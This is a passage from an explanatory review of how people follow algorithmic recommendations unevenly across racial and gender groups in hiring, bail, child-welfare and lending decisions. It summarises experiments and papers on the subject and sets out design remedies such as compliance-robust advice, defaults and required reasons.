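When the bias was moderate, participants' choices favoured white candidates about as often as the recommendations did. Participants may still have disagreed with the tool on a number of individual tasks, because two sets of decisions can have the same overall rate but differ case by case. In the severe conditions, the recommendation always favoured the same side, so the share of choices favouring that side was also the rate of agreement, about 85 to 91 percent.

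Participants followed the bias almost equally often whether it matched or contradicted a common American stereotype that associates white people with high-status work. For high-status jobs, they followed severe bias 90.4 percent of the time when it matched the stereotype and 90.7 percent when it contradicted it. For low-status jobs, the rates were 86.2 and 84.8 percent. The experiment is strong evidence that people can pass on a tool's bias, but it does not support the idea that they do so mainly when the bias is stereotypical.

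Participants' biases did not explain their choices either. Each participant took an implicit association test, which measured how strongly they associated race with status by how quickly they sorted words and pictures. They also answered direct questions about the competence of different racial groups. In an exploratory analysis, neither measure significantly improved predictions of whom they would choose, even when the researchers allowed its effect to vary with the advice. This fits the Joint Research Centre finding that advice did not increase the effect of personal preferences, although in that study the preferences did affect choices.

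The high agreement rates probably overstate how often recruiters would follow a tool in ordinary hiring. The candidates were similarly qualified and participants had little time, so the recommendation was one of the few reasons to choose one candidate over another. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment saw more varied applicants and followed the tools much less. Recruiters are therefore unlikely to follow 90 percent of a tool's recommendations in ordinary hiring, but a biased tool could have a large effect when candidates are hard to tell apart.

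Wilson and colleagues also varied whether participants took the implicit association test before or after screening résumés. They report that taking it first increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13 percent. The order of the tasks significantly changed how choices differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but no individual comparison between the two orders was significant, so the reported increase is uncertain. The significant result also combined tasks with and without advice, so it does not show that taking the test first made people better at resisting biased recommendations.

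Participants who doubted the tool could still be influenced by it. For high-status jobs, those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the advice severely favoured non-white ones. Those who called the advice unimportant barely responded to severe bias that matched the stereotype, but changed their choices by 49 points on average when the bias contradicted it. This pattern is the reverse of selective adherence in its original sense. However, these results come from an exploratory analysis, and participants rated the advice only after using it.

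### Giving biased evaluators scores without a gender gap

A field experiment on a real web developer vacancy tested how unbiased advice affects biased reviewers. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, asked 507 people who worked in technology to each rate two male and two female applicants from 0 to 100. The evaluators knew that their ratings would help decide who progressed, and most had hiring experience. Some saw applicants' names, some saw names and a score from a commercial AI tool, and some saw neither.

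Evaluators who saw names but no AI scores rated men 2.9 points higher than women (74.5 versus 71.6). Evaluators rated the two groups equally when names were hidden, which suggests the gap was a response to gender. The AI scores had no significant gender gap, averaging 32 for women and 30 for men. When evaluators saw both names and AI scores, the gap in their ratings was 1.1 points and no longer statistically significant.

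The scores clearly influenced evaluators, whose average rating fell from 73 to 56, 40 percent of the way to the AI's average of 31. The evidence that the scores reduced the average gender gap is weaker. The gap fell from 2.9 to 1.1 points, but that change has a margin of error of about 5 points, judging by the reported significance levels, so chance could explain it.

The evidence is stronger for the highest ratings, which matter most because employers usually interview only a few people. After adjusting for applicants' recorded characteristics, women's ratings at the 90th percentile were 3.0 points below men's without AI scores and 4.6 points above them with the scores. Under strong selective adherence, with evaluators accepting the AI's judgment mainly when it favoured men, the gap at the top should have persisted or grown.

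The tool also affected who completed an application. In a linked experiment with 726 people who had expressed interest in the job, Avery and colleagues randomly told applicants that either AI or a hiring team would assess their written interview. Expecting AI rather than the hiring team raised completion among women by about 18 percentage points, from 52 percent, and lowered it among men by 13 points, from 60 percent. Women made up 29 percent of the resulting pool under AI and 22 percent under the hiring team, though this difference was not statistically significant. An audit that starts with submitted applications would miss such an effect.

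Combining both experiments, the researchers estimate that AI increased women's representation at the 90th percentile of applicants by 160 percent. They also conclude that a tool would have to be substantially biased against women to leave them worse represented than they would be without AI. That conclusion depends on how biased the human evaluators already were. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals initially favoured women, and a tool that favoured men was enough to reverse the gap.

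Correcting the advice may also work in only some occupations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites an earlier experiment in which people chose from AI-generated lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted where reviewers had strong preferences.

### Recruiters who chose whether to use the tool

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* examines recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Since 2023, Jobindex has shown its recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters can check the list and then search the database for more people, or skip the list and rely on their own searches. The search results do not show names, photographs or gender.

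The study covers 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each group of candidates, the researchers divided the share of available women whom the tool or recruiter selected by the corresponding share of men. A ratio of 1 means equal shares, and a lower ratio means women were underrepresented. For the tool alone, they took its top recommendations for each job, matching the number of candidates recruiters had contacted.

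| Candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The tool's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| People recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| People recruiters contacted after checking the list | 0.85 |
| – from the list itself | 0.79 |
| – from later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters partly corrected the tool's underrepresentation of women. For jobs where they checked the list, the ratio was 0.66 among all 100 recommended candidates and 0.79 among those they contacted from it. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that recruiters were about 20 percent more likely to contact a recommended woman than a recommended man. Recruiters could not see gender, so this adherence gap in women's favour probably reflects other differences between the candidates or between the jobs for which recruiters used the list most.

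The claim that people and AI together produced the fairest results is weaker. Recruiters decided which lists to check, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. The tool's recommendations provide some evidence that they did. The ratio for its top recommendations was 0.71 in the jobs where recruiters checked the list, which implies roughly 0.68 in the others. This 0.03 difference is most of the 0.04 gap between recruiters who checked the list and those who skipped it. The paper's text reports this gap as 0.063 and significant, but that does not match its table.

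The ratios also compare selected candidates with everyone in the database, including people with no relevant qualifications. Under that measure, recruitment for electrician vacancies will appear to favor men even if recruiters treat qualified women fairly. Within the electrician category, women's rate of contact was still only 0.59 times men's, while among medical secretaries it was 2.43 times men's. Overall figures can therefore hide large differences between occupations. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7 percent of the variation, unlike in Kentucky, where most of the racial disparity came from differences between judges.

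### Were the recruiters' judgments better?

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately gave the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI scores than on those based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. These differences do not show which shortlists had better candidates.

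The AI scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' scores at predicting whether applicants had found a job, were employed and held a senior position 12 months later. Looking at later careers avoids part of the missing outcomes problem, because people whom a recruiter would have rejected can still find work elsewhere. But getting a job depends on other employers' decisions as well as ability, so the outcome may contain some of the same biases as the recruiters' scores. No recruiter saw the AI scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether recruiters would follow the advice equally for different groups.

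In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could make exceptions by hiring a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left their jobs sooner. If managers had mostly used valuable information that the test lacked, their exceptions should have led to better hires.

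This resembles the finding that most judges' overrides in one American city increased misconduct. It casts doubt on whether frequent overrides reflect expertise, but it does not show selective adherence, because managers could make equally poor exceptions for every group.

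## Finding out why advice is followed unevenly

An adherence gap can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not address another. Training judges to resist stereotypes won't close a gap caused by relevant facts the tool lacks, and adding those facts to the tool won't help if judges fear being blamed for a release. Before looking for causes in people's reasoning, an evaluator should check whether individual decision-makers treat the groups differently.

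### Gaps within and between judges

Suppose one judge follows lenient advice 90 percent of the time for everyone, and another follows it 70 percent of the time for everyone. The first judge hears the cases of 80 percent of white defendants, and the second hears those of 80 percent of Black defendants. Adherence is then

white defendants: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 percent

Black defendants: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74 percent.

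The gap is 12 points, although neither judge treats the groups differently. An evaluator can remove this part of a gap by comparing Black and white defendants who appeared before the same judge, then averaging the differences across judges. In this example, both differences are zero.

A real gap may combine both sources. If the second judge instead followed lenient advice for 78 percent of white defendants and 68 percent of Black defendants, the overall gap would be 15.2 points. The first judge's own gap would be 0 points and the second's would be 10. The two judges get equal weight because each hears 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other, so the second judge's unequal treatment accounts for 5 points of the overall gap. The other 10.2 points come from which judge hears whose case.

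The between-judge part still matters to defendants, even though each judge is equally strict with everyone. In the original example, 26 percent of Black defendants lose the lenient treatment that the tool recommended, compared with 14 percent of white defendants. If the court assigned cases to judges at random, adherence would be about 80 percent for both groups, but it can't do that when the judges sit in different counties.

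A within-judge comparison can also miss a judge's response to race. A judge who rejects lenient advice for everyone because most local defendants are Black would show no gap between Black defendants and others.

### Five explanations for the rest

Suppose judges still follow detention advice at different rates for two groups within their own caseloads. Five explanations are plausible, and the table shows what each predicts in three tests. The first test is an experiment that changes only the defendant's name. The second asks judges to estimate the defendant's risk as well as make a decision. The third checks whether overrides predict outcomes among people the tool does not distinguish between.

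| Explanation | Gap when only the name changes | Judge's own risk estimate | Overrides predict outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype-confirming reasoning | Remains | Differs by group | No |
| Useful information the tool lacks | Disappears | Differs from case to case | Yes |
| Goals the tool does not share | Disappears if the goal concerns something else, such as age | Can match the tool's | Not necessarily |
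| Fear of blame | Remains if one group's releases attract more blame | Can match the tool's | Not necessarily |
| Belief that scores are biased against a group | Remains | Differs by group | Only if the belief is correct |

No single test separates all five, and several causes may operate in the same court.

### Stereotypes and mistaken beliefs

If stereotypes are the cause, the gap should be wider among people who expressed more prejudice before they saw any advice. The gap should also reverse when the stereotype does, for instance between a job people associate with men and one they associate with women. The hiring experiments showed little sign of this, and the results of the Dutch experiments were mixed.

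A person can also follow advice unevenly because of an honest mistake about how much two groups differ. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a decision-maker who starts out overestimating the difference between two groups of otherwise similar people. This decision-maker wants to be accurate, understands how the tool works and revises beliefs rationally. The paper compares a group-blind tool, which gives similar people the same prediction, with a group-aware tool, which makes a separate prediction for each group.

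Suppose a recruiter expects men to score 65 on a work test and equally qualified women to score 55, when the true averages are 61 and 59. A group-blind tool predicts 60 for everyone. The recruiter reads this as the average of the two groups and goes on expecting 65 and 55. The recruiter therefore departs from the same prediction in opposite directions for men and women. A group-aware tool predicts 61 and 59. If the recruiter gives the tool three-quarters of the weight and the old belief one-quarter, the expected difference falls to

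0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points.

| Predicted difference in favour of men | Tool alone | Recruiter using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind tool | 0 points | 10 points |
| Group-aware tool | 2 points | 4 points |

The group-blind tool produces the smaller disparity when it decides alone and the larger one when it advises the recruiter. Gillis and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs whenever the tool has been trained on enough unbiased data and the decision-maker is uncertain enough to learn from the tool.

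One test based on the model is to give people accurate information about each group. This should shrink a gap in adherence that comes from a mistaken belief, but not one that comes from dislike or from a belief that no evidence can change.

Gillis and colleagues tried something similar with 1,241 people, who guessed how well others had done on six maths questions. Participants saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, and the average score of comparable people. The researchers randomised whether that average combined men and women or covered only the test-taker's own gender. Women had done better overall, but participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had. Those who saw separate averages rated men and women about equally.

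This supports the prediction that a group-blind tool can leave a disparity in place, but not the model's explanation for it. Participants with combined averages rated men and women of the same age and education about equally. They had misjudged how age and education related to women's and men's scores, whereas the model assumes that they underrate women relative to similar men. These results were preliminary. The Max Planck Society (2025) published an abstract of a later version for a talk. It describes a model that covers preferences as well as beliefs and reports that the experiment confirmed unintended effects of leaving out group information.

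### Distrust of the scores

Some people follow harsh advice less often for one group because they think the tool overstates that group's risk. For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that used the Public Safety Assessment, the tool tested in Dane County. The judges disagreed about whether such tools could be biased against people of colour. Two judges in the same courthouse could therefore discount the same defendant's score by different amounts.

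Distrust and stereotypes both make a person respond to the group rather than the individual case, but they usually have opposite effects. Distrust, unlike a negative stereotype, would explain why the Dutch civil servants followed low scores less often for the minority teacher.

An evaluator can first check whether the distrust is justified by comparing the groups' failure rates at the same score, using methods that allow for missing outcomes. If 30 percent of Black defendants and 40 percent of white defendants with a given score would fail, discounting the score for Black defendants makes decisions more accurate. If the rates are equal, the court could share that finding with a randomly chosen half of its judges. If distrust causes the gap in adherence, the gap should narrow among those judges.

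### Testing whether overrides carry information

If people override a tool because they have information it lacks, their overrides should predict outcomes among cases for which the tool has identical data. Alur and colleagues built a statistical test on this idea in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to hospital emergency admissions. Experts are rarely more accurate than algorithms, even in settings where they may have extra information, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The test therefore doesn't compare the doctor's accuracy with the algorithm's, since a doctor might notice an important symptom and still make more mistakes overall.

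Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to college advising at Georgia State University. From 2016 the university randomly assigned some new students to an intensive programme, in which specially trained advisers used an early-warning system and met students regularly. After four years these students had higher grades and more credits than the control group. The trial compared whole programmes, so it could not show how much the advisers' own judgment contributed.

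For each meeting, advisers had logged which of 20 actions they took, such as correcting a student's schedule. The researchers tested each action separately, using data on 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

1. They paired students who were in the same semester and looked nearly identical in the records from when they enrolled. They left out race and ethnicity, which the university's warning systems do not use.
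2. They measured how well the action predicted an outcome, such as a grade average of at least 3.5 that term.
3. For each pair, they randomly either swapped the two students' actions or left them alone, then measured the prediction again.
4. They repeated the random swaps many times. If the real actions predict outcomes better than 980 of 999 swapped versions, for example, the p-value is 0.02.

If the advisers' choices were unrelated to the outcome after accounting for the records, swapping should make no systematic difference. Five of the 20 types of action passed the test, though all five had p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 after correction for multiple testing. Those five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 logged actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of actions were potentially "expertly targeted". That figure is best read as an upper limit for those five types, because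 it counts every use of them, including routine ones.

Passing the test is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not prove it. An adviser's action can change a student's grades, and Schechtman and colleagues prove that one cannot tell this effect from good targeting using only records of actions and outcomes. Three of the five actions predicted low grades, perhaps because advisers identified students in trouble or because their advice did harm. Another action, recommending a schedule, predicted that students would return the next term, perhaps because the students who asked for a schedule already planned to return.

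The advisers' notes help to choose between these readings. Of the 166 reasons they gave for telling a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, such as missing an earlier meeting. This supports the idea that advisers were responding to signs of trouble. Other notes contain facts that a database probably wouldn't include. For example, one student had a health condition that made walking difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together.

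The study still does not test overrides. The researchers did not have the warning system's risk scores, so they could not tell when advisers departed from them. They also matched students on records from enrolment, and a tool that tracked missed appointments or last term's grades would include some of the information the advisers had.

### Repeating the test for each group

To test overrides, an evaluator would pair people from the same group who match on the score and on every fact the tool uses. Both people in a pair need a recorded outcome, so a detained defendant cannot be compared with a released one. Child welfare suits this test better when hospital records cover all families, as they did in Colorado.

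Suppose an evaluator finds 200 pairs of low-scoring families in each group. In every pair, staff investigated one family against the tool's advice and did not investigate the other.

| Later injury to a child | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the investigated family | 26 pairs | 19 pairs |
| Only in the other family | 10 pairs | 17 pairs |
| In both or neither | 164 pairs | 164 pairs |

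If staff had no extra information and investigations had no effect, the 36 pairs with different outcomes in each group would split about evenly. A split at least as lopsided as group A's 26 to 10 in that direction would then occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, while group B's 19 to 17 is close to even. This difference suggests, but does not establish, that staff have good reasons for overrides in group A and are guessing in group B.

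The injury rate was higher among investigated families than among other families, by 8 percentage points in group A and 1 point in group B. The 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 8, so the data do not establish that the groups differ. The evaluator has to test that difference directly, because groups that are alike can easily produce one significant result and one insignificant result. Successful investigations can also hide good judgment, since staff may have found the children in group B who were in most danger and then prevented their injuries.

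### Agreeing with the estimate but not the advice

Sometimes a judge accepts that a defendant is high-risk and releases the person anyway. Missing information cannot explain that override, but the judge may have a different goal from the tool or fear the consequences of a mistake. Collecting judges' risk estimates as well as their decisions helps researchers identify these cases.

Leniency towards young defendants is the clearest case of a different goal. It can produce a racial gap in adherence even if judges don't respond to race. Suppose judges follow harsh advice for 40 percent of defendants under 25 and 70 percent of older ones. Among defendants who receive harsh advice, suppose 30 percent of racial group A and 60 percent of racial group B are under 25. Judges will then follow harsh advice for 61 percent of group A and 52 percent of group B. The gap disappears when the evaluator compares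 defendants in the same age range.

Other goals are harder to recognise. The judges whom DeMichele and colleagues interviewed used criminal background and past violence to assess how blameworthy a defendant was, although the tool predicts only future conduct. Their decisions would look the same as those of a judge who counted criminal history twice. Asking judges to estimate the risk themselves could distinguish the two explanations, because double-counting should raise a judge's estimate above the tool's, while a concern with blameworthiness need not.

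Fear of blame has a different signature, which McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, set out in a model. A mistake costs their decision-maker more when it went against the advice. In bail, let a be the cost of a needless detention, b the cost of a release that ends in misconduct, and Δ the extra cost if that release went against advice to detain. For a defendant whose risk is p, the expected cost of release is p(b + Δ) and the expected cost of detention is (1 − p)a. The judge therefore releases anyone whose risk is below

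a ÷ (a + b + Δ).

If a is 1 and b is 3, the limit is 25 percent when Δ is 0 and 10 percent when Δ is 6. Suppose the tool recommends detention, but the judge learns that the defendant's employer will drive him to court, and so estimates his risk at 15 percent. A judge with no fear of blame (Δ = 0) would release him, while a judge with a Δ of 6 would detain him despite having the same information and the same estimate of his risk.

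McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge interprets the advice correctly and agrees with the court about a and b. Under those assumptions, a higher Δ increases adherence but worsens decisions by the court's own standard, because the judge sets aside useful knowledge. If Δ is large enough, giving advice can be worse than giving none. The effect disappears when the judge is certain how the defendant will behave, and it can be very large when the outcome is hard to predict.

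Judges probably expect more blame for a mistaken release than for a mistaken detention, since nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved. Fear of blame should therefore strengthen adherence to detention advice more than to release advice. This alone doesn't explain Kentucky, where lenient advice changed decisions even when it added almost no information. Albright suggests that lenient advice lets a judge share the blame for a release, which could explain the Kentucky result.

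The model does not include groups, but it implies two ways a gap could arise without any prejudice on the judge's part. Releasing someone from one group may attract more criticism, which makes Δ larger for that group. In that case, the gap should widen before a contested election or after a publicised crime. Alternatively, judges may know less about one group's cases, perhaps because the defence lawyers have less time to prepare, and so rely more on the advice. That gap should narrow if judges receive fuller files for everyone.

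### Reasons that records hide

Interviews can reveal motives that officials would be unlikely to write on a form. One pretrial officer told Riley that people accused of sex offences against children often have no criminal record, but still opposes their release because of how it would look. After prosecutors made staff at one agency feel personally responsible for a recommendation, the agency added a disclaimer to its reports saying that the computer had generated it. These accounts are direct evidence of fear of blame, but they cannot show how common it is or whether it affects one racial group more than another.

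The rules for recording overrides can hide reasons too. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should not override more than 15 percent of recommendations. Some officers avoid the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and describing "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in a note to the court. If the judge then departs from the recommendation because of the note, the data will show only the judge's override, even though it began with the officer. To distinguish these cases from overrides that began with the judge, an evaluator needs the text of the notes as well as the recommendations.

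The reason for uneven treatment can also lie in cases that have no score. Virginia's tool produces no score without the jail interview, and officers suspected that jail staff sometimes reported that defendants had declined it when nobody had properly offered it. A public defender told Riley that the court uses a note about a lack of cooperation against the defendant. If such false reports are more common for one group, its members will face harsher decisions for a reason that comparing advice with decisions can't detect.

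## Designing advice and review rules for uneven use

An agency usually has to choose a tool before it knows how its staff will respond to the advice. Ge and colleagues therefore look for advice that cannot make the gap between groups wider than it is in people's own decisions, whichever recommendations they follow. They call such advice compliance-robustly fair. It is not guaranteed to narrow the gap, because staff who ignore every recommendation will decide as before.

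### Advice that cannot widen a gap

Suppose loan officers working alone approve 50 percent of qualified applicants in group A and 70 percent in group B. One tool recommends approving 80 percent of qualified applicants in each group, and another recommends approving 60 percent.

| Officers follow the advice for | Approved with 80% advice (A, B) | Gap | Approved with 60% advice (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
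| Nobody | 50%, 70% | 20 points | 50%, 70% | 20 points |
| Group A only | 80%, 70% | 10 points, favouring A | 60%, 70% | 10 points |
| Group B only | 50%, 80% | 30 points | 50%, 60% | 10 points |
| Both groups | 80%, 80% | 0 | 60%, 60% | 0 |

Both tools satisfy equal opportunity, but if officers follow the 80 percent tool only for group B, the gap grows from 20 points to 30. With the 60 percent tool, no pattern in the table widens the gap.

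Checking averages is not enough, because officers may follow advice only for certain kinds of applicant. Suppose half of the qualified applicants in each group have salaried jobs and half are self-employed. Officers approve 70 percent of salaried applicants and 30 percent of self-employed ones in group A, for an average of 50 percent. In group B they approve 80 and 60 percent, for an average of 70. If the tool recommends approving 60 percent of every kind of applicant and officers follow it only for salaried applicants in group A, that group's average falls to 45 percent and the gap grows from 20 to 25 points. Recommending 75 percent of salaried and 45 percent of self-employed applicants in both groups would not widen the gap, even if officers followed the advice for only some of these kinds of applicant.

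The theorem states exactly when advice is safe. Let h(x, g) be the rate at which people approve cases of type x in group g without advice, and m(x, g) the rate at which the tool recommends approval. Let H(g) and M(g) be the averages of these rates across the types of qualified people in each group. If group A is worse off without advice, the advice is compliance-robustly fair if and only if

m(x, A) ≥ h(x, A) for every type x,

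m(x, B) ≤ h(x, B) for every type x, and

|M(B) − M(A)| ≤ H(B) − H(A).

For every type of case, the advice must be at least as favourable to group A as people's decisions already are, and no more favourable to group B. The gap between the groups must also be no larger in the advice than in those decisions.

Under the first two conditions, following more of the advice can only raise group A's approval rate and lower group B's, so the original gap cannot grow. It could reverse, with group A ahead, but the reversal is largest when people follow all of the advice, and the third condition limits its size in that case. Conversely, if the advice is too low for one type of case in group A, people can widen the gap by following it only for those cases. The same reasoning applies to people who follow advice at random or average it with their own opinion.

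### What the guarantee costs

When officers follow the 60 percent tool only for group B, they turn down 10 more of every 100 qualified applicants in that group and approve no additional applicants in group A. The gap narrows only because some people are worse off. When officers follow the 80 percent tool only for group B, 10 more qualified people get loans and nobody loses one, yet that tool fails the test.

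The guarantee does not always require this kind of loss. Advice at 70 percent for both groups also meets the conditions and would help group A without lowering group B's rate. But no compliance-robust advice can help the 30 percent of qualified applicants in group B whom officers wrongly turn down.

When people already treat the groups equally, the rule is even stricter, and only advice that copies what they already do satisfies it. Before the 2011 reform, Kentucky's judges gave lenient bail to white and Black defendants at nearly the same rate. Applied to those rates, the rule would have barred almost any recommendation of greater leniency, including one that helped both groups but helped white defendants more.

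Compliance-robust fairness can also conflict with accuracy and with fairness in isolation, meaning equal opportunity in the advice itself. Ge and colleagues prove this with an extreme case. Suppose 90 percent of group B and 10 percent of group A would repay a loan, and nothing else distinguishes the applicants. Officers approve 90 percent of group B and 5 percent of group A. Their average squared error is 0.091, where 0 is perfect. Any advice that gives both groups the same approval rate has an error of at least 0.25. Advice that raised group A's rate to 10 percent would improve accuracy slightly and could not widen the gap, but it would still be very unequal.

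Advice can be accurate, compliance-robust and fair in isolation when the most accurate advice is already fair. Otherwise, the researchers suggest that a designer may prefer accurate, compliance-robust advice to advice that is fair in isolation. That choice would be hard to defend to a rejected applicant in group A, because the tool itself would recommend applicants from that group less often.

This approach also raises a legal problem. A tool can sometimes meet the conditions without using the applicant's group, as the advice for salaried and self-employed applicants does. But if officers favour group A for even one type of case, the same advice for both groups can't meet them, because it would have to be at least as high as group A's rate and no higher than group B's, which is lower. The tool would then have to advise differently on two people who differ only in their group. American constitutional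 law permits government decisions based on race only in narrow circumstances, so a court could rarely use such a tool, even to reduce a disparity. Ge and colleagues do not discuss whether their approach would be lawful.

### A simulation with Virginia's judges

Ge and colleagues tested their method on sentencing records from Virginia, where judges began receiving risk scores in 2002. They used 15,106 earlier sentences to estimate how each judge decided without the tool. They treated a sentence well below the state's guidelines as a sign that the judge considered the person low-risk. They used another 7,327 sentences, passed in 2003 and 2004, to estimate when each judge followed the tool. They then simulated how 170 judges would have responded to different advice.

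The most accurate advice widened the racial gap for 54 percent of judges. Advice that satisfied equal opportunity improved accuracy and fairness on average, but it made 27 percent of judges less accurate and widened the gap for 14 percent. Compliance-robust advice improved accuracy and fairness for almost every judge. It widened the gap for only two judges, by a negligible amount that the researchers attribute to estimation error.

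This comparison assumes that judges would follow each new tool in the same cases in which they followed the old one. The fairness guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption, but it requires knowing how judges decide without advice. If estimates of those decisions are wrong by up to 5 percentage points, the gap could widen by up to 20. A light sentence may also reflect sympathy for the defendant rather than a belief that the risk is low. The simulation is good evidence that advice can be fair in isolation and still make some judges less fair, but weaker evidence that a court could meet the guarantee in practice.

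The advice in the simulation depends on the defendant's race and on the judge. Stricter judges receive stricter advice, so two people with identical records could get different recommendations if they appeared before different judges. This protects against a wider racial gap within each judge's cases but leaves much of the difference between judges in place.

*Mind the Gap* (2023) instead estimates how people respond to recommendations and designs the advice around those responses. This could make the advice more helpful, because the designer need not guard against patterns that never occur. But a tool gives everyone with the same record the same label, so researchers can't compare similar people who received different advice. The method therefore relies on variation in officials' decisions and assumes that the records contain every important fact behind those decisions. Its estimates could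 also go out of date if people change how they use the tool, as Kentucky's judges did.

### When an unprejudiced judge has reason to use race

Morgan and Pass (2017) prove in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* that a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy in each case can have a reason to follow fair advice differently for different groups. They call a tool fair if its error rates are the same for every group. Their decision-maker sees both the tool's output and the person's group.

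Their paper cites Florida data in which 56 percent of Black defendants and 42 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a tool flags 70 percent of those who would reoffend and 30 percent of those who would not, regardless of race. Of every 100 Black defendants, it flags about 39 who would reoffend and 13 who would not, so 75 percent of flagged Black defendants would reoffend. Among flagged white defendants, 63 percent would. A judge who applies the same rule to everyone, detaining anyone whose risk is above 70 percent, will detain flagged Black defendants and release flagged white ones.

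Morgan and Pass show that this problem arises unless the groups have nearly equal rates of reoffending, or the tool's data perfectly separate people who will reoffend from those who won't. Their theorem implies that ignoring race makes the judge less accurate for some decisions, but not that every judge will use race. In the example, a judge with a limit of 60 or 80 percent would treat flagged people of both races alike.

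Training against stereotypes would not remove this incentive, because it does not come from a stereotype. The designer could instead give the tool predictive parity, so that a flag means the same risk for both races. The judge would then have less reason to consider race, but the tool's error rates would differ between races.

### Hiding the group

Another option is to hide the group from the decision-maker. If the judge in the Florida example saw only the flag, the final decisions would keep the tool's equal error rates across groups. The web developer experiment by Avery and colleagues supports this approach, since hiding applicants' names removed the gender gap in ratings.

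Hiding names does not hide everything related to a person's group. Danish recruiters contacted women at lower rates than men even though their search results showed neither names nor gender. In many courtrooms, the judge sees the defendant. Hiding the group works best for decisions made from a file, and even then a work history or address may reveal it.

Hiding the group from the tool can leave a user's mistaken belief uncorrected. In the maths-test experiment in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, separate averages for men and women removed an overall gap in participants' guesses. But among test-takers of the same age and education, separate averages opened a gap in women's favour where there had been almost none. Women had done better, so the guesses became more accurate. An employer that wants equally qualified men and women to receive equal ratings might still object.

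### Defaults and required reasons

A default is the decision that takes effect unless someone changes it. Defaults can change decisions considerably, as in Allegheny County, where the racial gap in investigations fell most at scores that usually triggered an investigation. A default can narrow or widen an adherence gap, depending on whose cases it changes. Suppose judges override release advice for 10 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B. If a default prevents half of the overrides in each group, the gap falls from 15 percentage points to 7.5. If it prevents 80 percent of overrides for group A but only 20 percent for group B, the gap rises to 18.

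How well a default works also depends on the quality of the advice behind it. Anwar and colleagues found smaller racial disparities in detention among judges who followed release advice more often, which supports a default of release in that setting. In Dane County, by contrast, always following the tool would have led to more needless cash bail, particularly for non-white defendants.

Many agencies require a written reason for an override. If this makes disagreement burdensome, people can set aside useful knowledge to avoid an override, as they can when they fear blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* shows that better-designed recommendations can reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

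A court could avoid part of the problem by requiring reasons for harsh decisions instead of for overrides. A judge would then have to explain every order of bail or detention, including those the tool recommended. Harsh decisions would take more work, but overriding the tool would take no more work than following it.

Neither rule would necessarily make judges treat groups alike. Suppose a judge requires money bail for anyone in group A with a risk above 30 percent and anyone in group B with a risk above 20 percent. If having to write a reason raises both thresholds by 5 points, fewer people will have to post money bail, but the threshold for group B will still be 10 points lower. Written reasons may help a supervisor notice such a difference, but only if they are specific, and Kentucky accepted "flight risk" as a sufficient reason.

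Requiring decision-makers to give reasons for overriding advice may reduce selective adherence, but the evidence for this is mostly theoretical. Kentucky introduced the requirement together with its lenient recommendation, so their effects cannot be separated in its data. In Allegheny County, supervisors who had to document a reason still declined to investigate 21 percent of the children in the "mandatory" category, so requiring reasons does not necessarily eliminate discretion.

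### Second review and warnings

Having a second person review overrides can catch individual mistakes, but it may miss disparities in cases where people follow the advice. In the earlier invented court, reviewing only harsh overrides, in which judges detained someone despite advice to release, would leave at least 7.5 points of the 18-point gap in release rates, because judges also followed detention advice more often for group B. Reviewers should therefore examine a sample of cases in which judges followed detention advice, as well as harsh overrides.

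The child welfare trial in Colorado cannot show whether a second opinion helps, because a team discussed every report, with or without seeing the score. A reviewer who shares the first person's assumptions or defers to that person may add little.

Some designers would apply extra scrutiny only where the tool is uncertain. In those cases, the tool could withhold its prediction or show it with a warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) calls the use of warnings selective friction and argues that it is easier to justify legally than withholding the prediction, because the decision-maker keeps the information. But the paper notes that if warnings lead to biased overrides in a particular setting, the organisation may have to consider alternatives such as training, fuller explanations or a requirement to give reasons.

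Warnings can create an adherence gap even when staff respond to them the same way for every group. Suppose a tool shows an uncertainty warning in 10 percent of cases in group A and 30 percent in group B, perhaps because its training data included fewer people from group B. If staff override 40 percent of recommendations with a warning and 10 percent of the rest, they will override 13 percent of the advice for group A and 19 percent for group B.

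### Deciding first, and learning from outcomes

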